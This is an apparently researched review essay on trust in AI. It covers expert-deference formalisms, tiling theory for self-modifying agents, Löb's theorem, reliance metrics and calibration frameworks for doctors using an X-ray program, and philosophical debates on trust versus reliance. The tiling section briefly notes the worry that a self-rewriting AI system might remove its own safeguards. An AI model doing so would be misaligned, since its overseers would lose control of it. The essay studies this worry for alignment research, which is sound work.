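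Total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on *every* measure of accuracy that rewards honest estimates. Expecting them to be more accurate on one such measure isn't enough, as an example from Dorst and colleagues shows, adapted here to wrist X-rays. A doctor expects 40 of the next 100 wrists to be fractured. The doctor also expects the X-ray program to give 50 of the wrists a 90% probability of fracture and the other 50 a 40% probability, and expects all 40 fractures to be in the first group. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. The program would score 0.165, against 0.24 for a doctor who gave every wrist 40%, even though the doctor expects both of the program's probabilities to be too high.

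Suppose, however, that treatment gains 1 for a fractured wrist and loses 7 for a healthy one. Coleman's threshold is then 87.5%, so a hospital following the program would treat all 50 wrists it forecast at 90%, gaining 40 and losing 70. The doctor alone would treat nobody and lose nothing. A hospital should therefore not hand treatment decisions to a program merely because it beats the doctors on an average score.

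### Trust over a limited set of decisions

Hardly anyone would let a weather forecaster choose their career, but a person can limit total trust to certain quantities, much as Lee and See's well-calibrated operator trusts a machine for one function and not another. *Local Trust* gives the example of a forecaster, Alice, whose probability of rain is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Someone who initially gives rain a 40% probability raises it to 75% on learning that Alice is *at least* 75% sure, but only to 70% on learning that she is *exactly* 75% sure, because they think she is slightly overconfident at that level. They would still let her choose for them in any bet on rain.

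Suppose Alice forecasts a 100% chance of rain on 6 days and it rains on all of them, and 75% on 30 days and it rains on 21. A bet on each day gains 2 if it rains and loses 5 if it doesn't. Someone who ignores her and always forecasts 40% never bets and gains nothing. If Alice decides, she bets on all 36 days and wins 27 times, for a net gain of 9. A listener who reads her 75% as 70% bets only on the 6 certain days and gains 12. Letting Alice decide is better than ignoring her, but hearing her forecast and correcting it is better still. Alice comes out ahead because she gains 12 on the 6 certain days and loses only 3 on the others. The X-ray program had no higher forecasts to make up for its overconfident 90%.

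Local trust is closer to how people use experts, but its theory is less complete. Dorst and colleagues proved that anyone who would delegate every decision in some area must totally trust the expert there, but they left the converse as a conjecture.

### Not wanting to modify the trustee

An AI system that acts on its own may never report a probability, and it may have aims that differ from the truster's. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in a way that applies to such systems. A truster trusts a trustee when the truster does not prefer to modify the trustee, given the opportunity. Trust in this sense is always relative to a list of possible modifications. A doctor who is free to change the X-ray program's alarm threshold, and prefers to leave it as it is, trusts the program with respect to that threshold.

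An odd consequence of this definition is that the doctor counts as trusting a bad program if every available modification would make it worse. The definition works better when many modifications are available, as they are to an agent that can rewrite its own code. Demski and colleagues mostly study this case, because such an AI system might remove its own safeguards. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

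Many agents would fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $10. On tails, they pay the agent $100, but only if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and the standard decision theories recommend refusing. Before the toss, an agent that follows one of these theories would want to rewrite its later self so that it pays, which means it doesn't trust itself by Demski and colleagues' definition.

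Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids this by having the agent do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues prove a theorem about each of two versions of it. In the later version, the agent chooses a complete policy at once, meaning an action for every observation it might make. The theorem for this version assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on how the agent ends up behaving and not on whether it rewrote itself. Such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes rewriting itself, because some policy without the rewriting leads to the same behaviour. The result is nearly true by definition. Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything and the agent never has to trust a decision it can't foresee.

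In Dai's original version, the agent chooses one action at a time, so it has later decisions to trust. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red, and it would prefer to rewrite itself to press green both times. The second theorem therefore adds a coordination assumption. If some complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy, judged singly, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. With fairness and coordination, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

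Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this explains little. They write that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then prove a third theorem, in which the agent knows that it will follow its decision rule but not what it will choose. This version requires the agent to know how good its choice will be before making it, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding the move. It also limits each self-modification to changing a single response. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski describes a follow-up paper that gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, rather than treating self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works.

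### Why an agent that needs proof cannot trust its equal

Research on tiling began with agents that act only on what they can prove. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted such an agent to approve the construction of agents very like itself. The obstacle was a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), one proof system trusts another about a statement $\varphi$ if it can prove that $\varphi$ is true whenever the other system proves it. Löb's theorem applies to any system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can trust itself about $\varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$:

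$$\Box(\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi) \rightarrow \Box\varphi,$$

where $\Box\varphi$ means that the system can prove $\varphi$. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof, which uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let $\psi$ be the sentence "if the system can prove $\psi$, then $\varphi$ is true".
2. If the system could prove $\psi$, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these would give it a proof of $\varphi$. The system can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that $\Box\psi$ implies $\Box\varphi$.
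3. Suppose the system trusts itself about $\varphi$, so it can prove that $\Box\varphi$ implies $\varphi$. Then it can prove that $\Box\psi$ implies $\varphi$. But that is just what $\psi$ asserts, so it has proved $\psi$.
4. Having proved $\psi$, it can prove $\Box\psi$, and so it can prove $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", a system that trusted itself about $\varphi$ could prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent system can trust itself about everything.

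Suppose an agent is about to switch on a successor that uses the same proof system and also acts only when it has proved an action safe. The agent knows that the successor will have a proof for everything it does, but to conclude that those actions will be safe, the agent would have to trust proofs in its own system. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions that it can already prove safe, and a successor is of little use if the agent must check every action beforehand. The agent could trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation would be weaker than the last.

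There are ways around this, but none is very attractive. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) cites two constructions of an endless line of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and their strength never falls below a set level. In one well-known construction of this kind, the agents also prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. Weaver also considers forbidding the successor to act and using it only to find proofs, but this would give up most of the reason for building it.

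Standard logics of belief and knowledge have the same problem. The most common logic of knowledge takes as an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach shows that if such an agent can also form sentences like $\psi$, it "knows" every statement, including the false ones. He proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

Löb's theorem can also help equals to cooperate. Two copies of a program can cooperate even if each does so only after finding a proof, below some maximum length, that the other will cooperate. If there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows from this that such a proof exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the argument for copies that can search long enough proofs. Neither copy has to trust the other's reasoning,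 since each finds the proof for itself.

The theorem is a problem for agents that insist on certainty, but few agents need certainty to trust another. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so their own agents maximise expected value instead of looking for proofs. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports losing interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

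### Knowing that a justification exists

Most people who use software have some reason to think it works, but no proof or calculated probability that it does. Genco (2024) builds a logic around such reasons in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*. In this logic, trusting a program to do a task requires knowing that a justification exists for the claim that it does the task. Genco has in mind the sort of evidence a court would consider, not a mathematical proof. A doctor could trust the X-ray program in this sense by knowing that a regulator holds good test results for it, without having read them.

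Trust then depends on how the truster comes across the program. Genco's example is someone who trusts software from its official website but not a pirated copy with exactly the same code. Many logics of knowledge can't represent this person, because they assume that an agent who knows something about a thing under one name also knows it under any other name. Genco's logic allows this step only if the agent knows that the two names refer to the same thing. It also has no rule that whatever is provable has a justification, so a proof that the two copies are identical gives no reason to trust the pirated one to a user who hasn't seen the proof or can't follow it. The user's caution is sensible, since for all they know someone has tampered with the pirated copy.

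### Checking a real system

These accounts give conditions under which a truster would be justified in handing over a decision, but no procedure for finding out whether a particular system meets them. Dorst and colleagues come closest, with a test that a computer can run. An expert passes if each of its possible sets of opinions is an average of two things: what it would think on learning that those opinions were the expert's, and the other sets of opinions it considers possible. But someone has to supply all those opinions and the truster's own probabilities first.

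Those probabilities may be wrong. In *Local Trust*, whether someone trusts Alice depends only on how that person would react to her forecasts, not on her actual calibration, as its authors explain in a reply to a reader. A doctor with mistaken beliefs about the X-ray program could therefore totally trust it even if it did no better than a coin toss. The doctor would have to compare the program's answers with later scans to discover the mistake.

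The theorems about self-modification are even further from practice, because they assume fairness and coordination and give no way to check either. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes tiling results as still "very theoretical" and far from giving engineers advice that isn't obvious. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research mentoring programme, lists how one agent can trust another among the "fundamental unknowns" in arguing that an AI system is safe.

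## The case that people's trust can be matched to what a system deserves

People already use AI systems that nobody has shown to deserve the authority to act on their behalf, and they trust some of them too much and others too little. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) write that the goal of calibration is for a user to trust a model as much as it deserves, but not more.

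Matching trust to what a system deserves is different from trying to make people trust AI. A company can raise trust in its X-ray program by redesigning the screen, but if the program reads wrists no better than before, the redesign may only produce over-trust. Distrust can also be useful. A hospital may be unable to buy a program that reads every kind of X-ray well, but doctors who distrust its program only on children's wrists, which it reads poorly, can still use it on adults'.

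### Trust in a contract

How much trust a system deserves depends on what people are trusting it to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people can have good reason to trust a program whose overall accuracy is no better than chance. Suppose a bank's program predicts whether 100 applicants will repay a loan. It is right for 40 of the 50 with salaried jobs but only 10 of the 50 who are self-employed, so it is right half the time. A loan officer who knows this can follow the program for salaried applicants, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right for 80 of the 100. A coin toss would also be right about half the time, but nobody could use it this way. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on being able to tell when it is right and when it is wrong.

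More generally, they hold that trust in AI is always trust that a system will keep a contract, meaning any behaviour the user counts on. Reading adult wrists correctly is one contract, and keeping patients' images private is another. A person trusts a system to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable if it doesn't. On this definition, someone who sees no risk isn't trusting the system, so asking people in an experiment whether they trust a program's answer to a trivial question doesn't measure trust.

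A person can trust a system to keep one contract and not another, which fits Lee and See's idea of functional specificity. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want developers to state the contracts explicitly. Otherwise, a user may count on behaviour the developer never meant to promise.

### Whether trustworthiness causes the trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts an X-ray program because it has an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the program may well be accurate. But if its accuracy fell and the interface stayed the same, the doctor would trust it just as much. The doctor's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the program never makes a mistake.

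This definition suggests an experiment in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system better or worse without changing anything else.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust changes with how well a system performs, the more of that trust is warranted. Suppose that, in a trial on old images with no patients at risk, a hospital replaces a program that is right on 92 wrists in 100 with one that is right on 70. Farah, who likes the interface, expected 92 before the change and still expects 92 a month later. Tom, who checks the answers against later scans, expected 99 before and expects 77 now. Tom's estimate was 7 too high both times, but more of his trust is warranted because it fell with the program's accuracy.

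Farah's trust was perfectly calibrated before the change, but unwarranted. Tom over-trusted both versions by 7 wrists in 100, but his trust is warranted because it fell exactly as far as the program's accuracy. This example shows that trust can have either property without the other, although Jacovi and colleagues treat "calibrated" as another name for "warranted". Their experiment measures something closer to what Lee and See call resolution, so questionnaire ratings are enough for it.

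The experiment can also miss warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a system reasons as the user thinks it should, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence about its behaviour, such as test results. A doctor who trusts the program because a regulator tested it won't react to a secret replacement until someone tests the new version. But the original program tested well because it was trustworthy, so its trustworthiness did cause the doctor's trust. A fairer experiment would give different doctors different versions, each with its real test results, and compare how much they trust them. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that methods for checking whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped.

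### Counting right and wrong reliance

Most recent experiments avoid the difficulty of measuring an attitude by recording what people do with advice. Suppose two doctors each read 100 wrists with a program that is right on 80, and they have only to say whether the wrist is fractured:

| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
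| Doctor A | 68 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Doctor B | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Doctor A accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejects 12 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 15%. Doctor B's rates are 10% and 2.5%. Yet both doctors accept the program's answer on 80 wrists, the same number it gets right. A hospital that compared only those totals would think both doctors well calibrated, although Doctor A gets 76 wrists right and Doctor B gets 96.

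*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, found that researchers don't agree on how to calculate these rates. Its own formulas divide by the number of cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI, instead of by the number of right or wrong answers. Two studies could therefore report different rates for identical behaviour.

The table also doesn't show what the doctors would have decided alone. If Doctor A had already misread a wrist when the program gave the same wrong answer, the program didn't cause the mistake. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people therefore gave their own answer first, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. This lets researchers calculate two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own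 answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a doctor and the program disagree about 100 wrists, and the program is right on 60 and the doctor on 40. The doctor switches to the program's answer on 46 of the 60, so relative AI reliance is 46/60, or about 77%. The doctor also switches on 24 of the 40 and keeps the correct answer on the other 16, so relative self-reliance is 16/40, or 40%. This doctor usually accepts the program's advice when it is right, but also accepts it more than half the time when it is wrong.

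Researchers who take what the review calls the dominance view ask whether the technology leads people to better or worse decisions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that they measure this with odds ratios instead of proportions. Their terms can confuse readers of other studies. When a doctor gives up a wrong answer for the program's right one, they call it "beneficial over-reliance", while most researchers count it as appropriate reliance.

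All these measures require a known correct answer. They work for questions such as whether a wrist is fractured, but the review points out that a generative AI system's output often has no single right answer. A doctor might accept half of a program's summary of a patient's history and rewrite the rest, and it isn't clear how to record that in the table.

### What an ideal decision-maker would do

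Even when researchers have an answer key, it seems unfair to blame people for accepting wrong advice they could not have recognised as wrong. Blaming them can also lead researchers to the wrong remedy. Doctor A got 76 wrists right, but would have got 80 by accepting all the program's advice. This suggests that Doctor A should rely on the program more, although the table shows far more over-reliance than under-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds the same contradiction in published experiments and proposes comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

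Their method starts by defining the decision problem in terms of what might be true, what the person can see, what they can choose, and what each outcome is worth. The person's own first answer and the AI's answer both count as recommendations, and the person decides which to follow. The reliance level is the probability that the person follows the AI when the two recommendations differ, because when they match, nobody can tell which one the person followed.

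Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0 on each of the 100 wrists where the doctor and the program disagreed. The image is clear for 60 of these wrists, and the program is right on 48 of them. The image is blurred for the other 40, and the program is right on only 12. The doctor can see whether an image is blurred but has no other clue about who is right. The doctor followed the program on 70 wrists, 50 with clear images and 20 with blurred ones.

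| Decision-maker | Clear images on which they follow the program | Blurred images on which they follow the program | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the program | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| The ideal decision-maker | 60 | 0 | 76 |
| The ideal decision-maker, made to follow the program 70 times | 60 | 10 | 72 |
| The doctor | 50 | 20 | 62 |

The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the higher of two scores, one from always following the program and the other from always following the doctor. Here it is the program's 60, because only 40 of the doctor's first answers were right. The benchmark, $R$, is the score of an ideal Bayesian decision-maker, who uses all the visible information to judge which of the two is more likely to be right. This decision-maker follows the program on clear images and the doctor on blurred ones, and expects to get 48 + 28 = 76 right. Combining the two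 can therefore add at most 16 correct answers to the baseline.

The appropriate reliance level is 60%, so this doctor over-relies at 70%. To find the cost, Guo and colleagues make the ideal decision-maker follow the program equally often but let them pick the best cases. The resulting score, $R^m$, is 72. With $B$ for the doctor's actual score, there are two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{76-72}{16} = 25\%$$

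$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{72-62}{16} = 62.5\%$$

Reliance loss is the share of the possible gain lost by following the program too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss is the share lost by following it on the wrong cases. The doctor achieves the remaining 12.5%. Persuading this doctor to trust the program a little less could recover the loss on at most 4 wrists, but teaching them to watch for blur could recover it on 10.

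The ideal decision-maker also accepts 12 wrong answers on clear images and rejects 12 right ones on blurred images. By the usual measures, that is an over-reliance rate of 30% and an under-reliance rate of 20%, although nobody with the same information could do better on average.

The distinction mattered when Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school entrance test with an AI's help. They relied on it too much, but this reduced their performance only slightly, and most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their judgements as well as the AI's.

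The benchmark is harder to calculate from real data than in the wrist example. Hardly any two hotel reviews are alike, so researchers can't count how often the AI is right about reviews just like this one. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating the observed cases as the only possible ones, which in effect tells the ideal decision-maker the right answers. In the wrist example, that would raise the benchmark from 76 to 100 and the doctor's discrimination loss from 62.5% to 70%. The upper bound therefore brings back some of the hindsight that the framework is meant to remove. Their main results use it, but they report reaching the same conclusions with a lower bound calculated by grouping similar cases.

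The framework assumes that people form their own view before taking advice. It also assumes that researchers can list the possible outcomes and agree on their value, which critics of calibration doubt for many real decisions. Where these assumptions hold, the framework is the best of these measures because it separates two faults that need different remedies and shows how much each one worsens outcomes.

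### A formula from the US standards body

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approached the subject from the user's side. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that NIST withdrew in January 2023, proposed an equation for how likely a user is to trust an AI system. In one line, it is

$$T = UTP \times UX \times \sum_{c=1}^{9} p_c\,\frac{m_c}{r}$$

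$UTP$ is the user's general readiness to trust AI, and $UX$ is how good the system is to use. Both lie between 0 and 1. The sum covers nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. For each characteristic $c$, $m_c$ is the system's measured score and $p_c$ is that characteristic's share of importance to the user. The risk of the setting, $r$, runs from 1 to 10.

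Stanton and Jensen compare a diagnostic system in a critical-care unit, where $r$ is 10, with a music recommender on a college campus, where $r$ is 2. Both are 90% accurate, and the diagnostic system scores at least as well on all nine characteristics. Their figures give sums of about 0.07 for the diagnostic system and 0.29 for the music recommender. Even a perfect diagnostic system could reach only 0.1, meaning at most one doctor in ten would trust it. Stanton and Jensen present the equation as an illustration, but it has a basic fault in that, like Marsh's situational trust, it mixes the stakes with the estimate.

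Os Keyes, in Real Life's *Standard Evasions*, made the broader criticism that NIST was modelling how users perceive AI systems without asking whether the systems deserve trust. Stanton and Jensen do write that a system's actual trustworthiness affects trust only to the extent that the user perceives it. That is reasonable as psychology, and they meant the draft to complement other NIST work on trustworthiness. But the equation cannot show that $T$ is too high. A more attractive interface raises $UX$ and therefore $T$, which is what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted trust. The examples also use the measured scores as if users knew them, although users who don't know them are the most likely to misplace trust.

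Keyes also objected to treating trust as a private matter between one user and one system. Employees may have to use software that tracks their work, so their use of it doesn't show that they trust it. Keyes and two colleagues interviewed trans people about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and found that they worried less about wrong answers than about what Amazon and Apple were trying to achieve. Contracts can express part of this, since someone can trust Siri to answer a question but not to keep the question private. But Jacovi and colleagues deliberately leave trust in the developer out of their model, so the objection applies to it too.

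### Scoring how well developers know a system

Steinmetz and colleagues, most of them at the US national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, instead give users information about the system and let them decide how much to trust it. For one stated task, their Trust Calibration Maturity Model rates a system from level 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions: performance characterization, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability.

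The performance rating describes how well people know the system's performance, not how good it is. A system is at level 2 if someone has measured its performance on a similar task. Level 3 requires systematic evaluation on the task itself, with at least one estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 requires developers to know the system's performance in every relevant respect and to measure how well people do when they use it. An X-ray program that is right about only 60% of wrists could therefore reach level 4, while one that scored 95% on a similar task might be at level 2. A doctor would need to see the accuracy figure next to the rating, as Steinmetz and colleagues intend.

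This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, since users can see from a low rating that little evidence supports the accuracy figure. But the dimensions don't all measure knowledge. The safety rating depends partly on the system's safeguards, and the usability rating on the quality of its interface. A program with a superb interface and unknown accuracy could score 4 for usability and 1 for performance, so users should never average the ratings. The model also depends on people adjusting their trust correctly when they receive this information, and only experiments on users can show whether they do.

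### Calibrating trust while people work

The chatbot built by Ding and colleagues tries to correct users' trust during a conversation. Its logs show that these corrections depend heavily on where the estimates of trust and trustworthiness come from. The estimate of the system's trustworthiness started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. The estimates of users' trust came from a questionnaire and started between 0.540 and 0.746. All fifteen sessions therefore began in "under-trust", before anyone had asked the chatbot anything. The prototype's standard message for users in that state was "You can rely on it to improve efficiency." But the benchmark covered other tasks, so its score didn't give users a good reason to rely on the chatbot.

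The threshold for acting on a gap caused a similar problem. Ding and colleagues set it lowest for legal tasks, at 0.06, and highest for hiring, at 0.08, so that the chatbot would intervene most readily where they judged the risk highest. But the gaps were smaller in the legal sessions and crossed the threshold least often, on 64% of steps, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for financial tasks.

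The study also contains something close to the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. Observers made some of the chatbot's answers worse without telling the participants, and lowered its trustworthiness score to match. In 16 of 25 cases, the estimate of the user's trust did not change, although the screen displayed the score. This is weak evidence that the trust was unwarranted, because the trust estimate mostly measures reliance, and some participants may have sensibly accepted an answer whose flaw did not affect their task.

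Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should compare the evidence behind the two estimates instead of subtracting one number from the other. A gap of 0.2 could mean that the user has missed a serious error and should trust the chatbot less, or that the observer has marked the chatbot down for a trivial error and should correct the score.

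## The case that trust is not an estimate of reliability

People who try to calibrate trust assume that it should rise and fall with the evidence about a system. Many philosophers think that an attitude that does this is not trust. A doctor who expects the X-ray program to be right on 92 wrists in 100 has made a prediction, and people can predict things without trusting anyone. *The Value of Trust* (Simpson, 2023) gives the example of someone who is sure that their worst enemy will take every opportunity to expose their flaws. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and much of the philosophical debate is about what that factor is.

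### Betrayal and disappointment

The distinction between betrayed trust and disappointed reliance comes from a 1986 paper by the philosopher Annette Baier, which began the modern debate. The standard example is the people of Königsberg, who supposedly timed part of their day by Immanuel Kant's walks. If Kant had stayed at home one afternoon, he would have disappointed but not betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to walk for their benefit. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates the distinction with a lecturer who leaves for class whenever a colleague walks past the door. The lecturer merely relies on the colleague, but can feel betrayed if the colleague promises to knock and doesn't.

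Suppose the colleague turns up on 95 days in 100, with or without the promise. The lecturer's estimate is 0.95 either way, and Coleman's rule leads to the same decision. The difference between trust and mere reliance therefore can't lie in the estimate. This is a good argument against the view that trust is nothing but a probability.

Baier thought that trust also involves relying on the other person's good will. People who trust someone accept that the person could harm them out of ill will, but don't expect it. Karen Jones (1996) described trust as optimism about the other person's good will and competence, along with the expectation that the other person will be moved by being counted on. Simpson collects several counterexamples to accounts of this kind. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor's professional judgement while knowing that the doctor finds them irritating,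 so trust doesn't require good will. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim, so relying on good will isn't enough for trust.

Katherine Hawley (2014) replaced good will with commitment. On her account, we trust someone when we believe they have a commitment to do something and rely on them to meet it, and we distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Kant had no commitment to his neighbours, so they had no reason to trust or distrust him about his walks.

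Hawley's account is also the closest to existing formal work. Bergstra and Burgess attach a probability to promises, a kind of commitment, but their probability does not represent the fact that breaking a promise wrongs somebody. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes this gap as the difference between expecting *that* someone will do something and expecting it *of* them. The objection is that a machine can pass Coleman's threshold without anyone being entitled to resent it when it fails.

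One reply is that betrayal is a poor test of trust. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes trusting a student to attend an online office hour. When the student doesn't appear, the teacher feels slightly annoyed rather than betrayed. Viehoff suggests that failures of trust have surprise in common, and people are also surprised when machines fail. But Kant's neighbours would also have been surprised, so surprise doesn't distinguish trust from reliance.

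It is better to concede Baier's distinction, which doesn't undermine the engineers' formulas. The right to complain matters a great deal for apologies, compensation and friendship, but it doesn't affect how often the X-ray program is right or whether a doctor should act on its report. Baier's argument shows only that the formulas are about reliance and the expectations behind it.

### Ryan's case against "trustworthy AI"

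Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. As Durán and Pozzi explain, Ryan distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the affective account, the trustee cares about the truster. On the normative account, the trustee ought to do what the truster expects and deserves blame for failing. On the rational account, the truster judges that the trustee is likely to perform. An AI system has no feelings towards its users and can't bear moral responsibility, so only the rational account applies to it, and Ryan regards that account as describing reliance rather than trust.

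Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning behind such criticisms:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will, or meets moral obligations to the truster.
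2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Calling the X-ray program either one would be a category mistake, like giving a number a colour. Ryan also worries that talk of trusting AI may mislead people about what it can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that make it. He recommends speaking of "reliable AI" instead.

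Chen resists the second premise, arguing that AI systems are products of human purposes, so they may get a kind of intention from their designers, and that people are increasingly vulnerable when these systems fail. Chen admits that vulnerability isn't enough, because people are vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them. The appeal to designers' intentions isn't much stronger, because if a program gets its purposes only from its designers, they seem to be the ones to blame when it fails.

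Ryan's argument is sound if trust requires a motive or an obligation, but accepting it would change only the terminology engineers use. Ryan accepts that people rely on AI systems and that some systems are more reliable than others, which is enough to apply Coleman's rule or a Beta distribution. A hospital persuaded by Ryan could replace "calibrated trust" with "accurate expectations of reliability" in its documents and otherwise continue as before.

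### Deciding to trust

Wentworth found the phrase "I decided to trust her" baffling, but in 1994 Holton had taken such decisions as evidence that trust isn't a belief. His example is a drama-class exercise in which someone closes their eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. The person has no settled belief that the others will catch them, and deciding whether to fall feels like deciding whether to trust. Nobody can decide to believe something in this way. Holton concludes that people can sometimes trust someone without believing that person will do what they are trusted to do.

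In another of Holton's cases, a shopkeeper puts a man with a conviction for petty theft in charge of the till. She isn't sure he won't steal, but he would never rejoin society if everyone refused to trust him. Simpson gives a more extreme example from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, in which Jean Valjean steals Bishop Myriel's silver. When the police bring him back, Myriel gives him the candlesticks as well and tells him to remember his promise to become an honest man, although Valjean has promised nothing. If trust were an estimate of reliability, Myriel's trust in Valjean would simply be a bad estimate.

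Nguyen replies that people take part in trust falls because they don't yet trust one another and want to learn how. He cites Pamela Hieronymi, who uses "entrusting" to mean acting as if you trust someone in order to build trust. The person who falls has decided to rely on the others and may come to trust them later.

Coleman's rule can also explain the shopkeeper's decision. Suppose a theft would cost her £200 and an honest day's work would earn her £50. She should then employ the man only if she thinks he is more than 80% likely to be honest. If she also values his return to honest life at £150, the threshold falls to 50%. With the same estimate of 70%, she would turn him away if she counted only the money but employ him if she also counted the value of his return to honest life.

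Her trust might also make him more honest. The rule still applies, because $P$ can stand for the probability that he will be honest *if she trusts him*. But his track record is then weaker evidence, since it may come from years in which nobody trusted him.

Some decisions are harder to fit into the rule. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, rumours spread that the young doctor Lydgate has taken a bribe. Two of Dorothea's friends want to wait for evidence, but Dorothea refuses because doubting him would mean giving up their friendship. Simpson observes that people sometimes won't trade one kind of value for any amount of another. If Dorothea would stand by Lydgate no matter what she lost by it, no finite value of $G$ represents her reasons, and Coleman's formula can't describe her decision.

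This does limit attempts to formalise trust between friends, but it matters little for machines. The doctor has no friendship with the X-ray program to protect, and the program won't read wrists any better because the doctor showed faith in it. Simpson himself concludes that even trust between people should normally follow the evidence, so that people trust those who deserve it.

### Whether calculated trust is a contradiction

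In 1993 Williamson argued that we should keep the word "trust" for family, friends and lovers, because in other relationships we should assume that people pursue their own interests with guile and a limited ability to calculate. He thought that calculation drives out trust, so "calculated trust" is a contradiction in terms. On this view, the manager at Hambros was managing a risk, not trusting the shipowner.

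Everyday manners give the idea some support. In an example of Simpson's, someone asks a passer-by the way to the station, thanks them for a clear answer, and immediately asks the next person the same question. This insults the first passer-by by treating them as a liar or a fool. Trusting someone expresses respect for them, and visibly checking up on them can take that respect away.

Lawrence Becker turned a similar thought into a dilemma for any theory that ties trust to evidence. If people should believe others only as far as they have reason to, trust seems to be either another name for sound strategy or a mistake. Jones described a problem with equating trust with sound strategy. Social scientists say that trust makes cooperation cheaper, but this can't be right if "trust" is just a general attitude towards cooperation, including cooperation that people secure with expensive contracts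 and guards.

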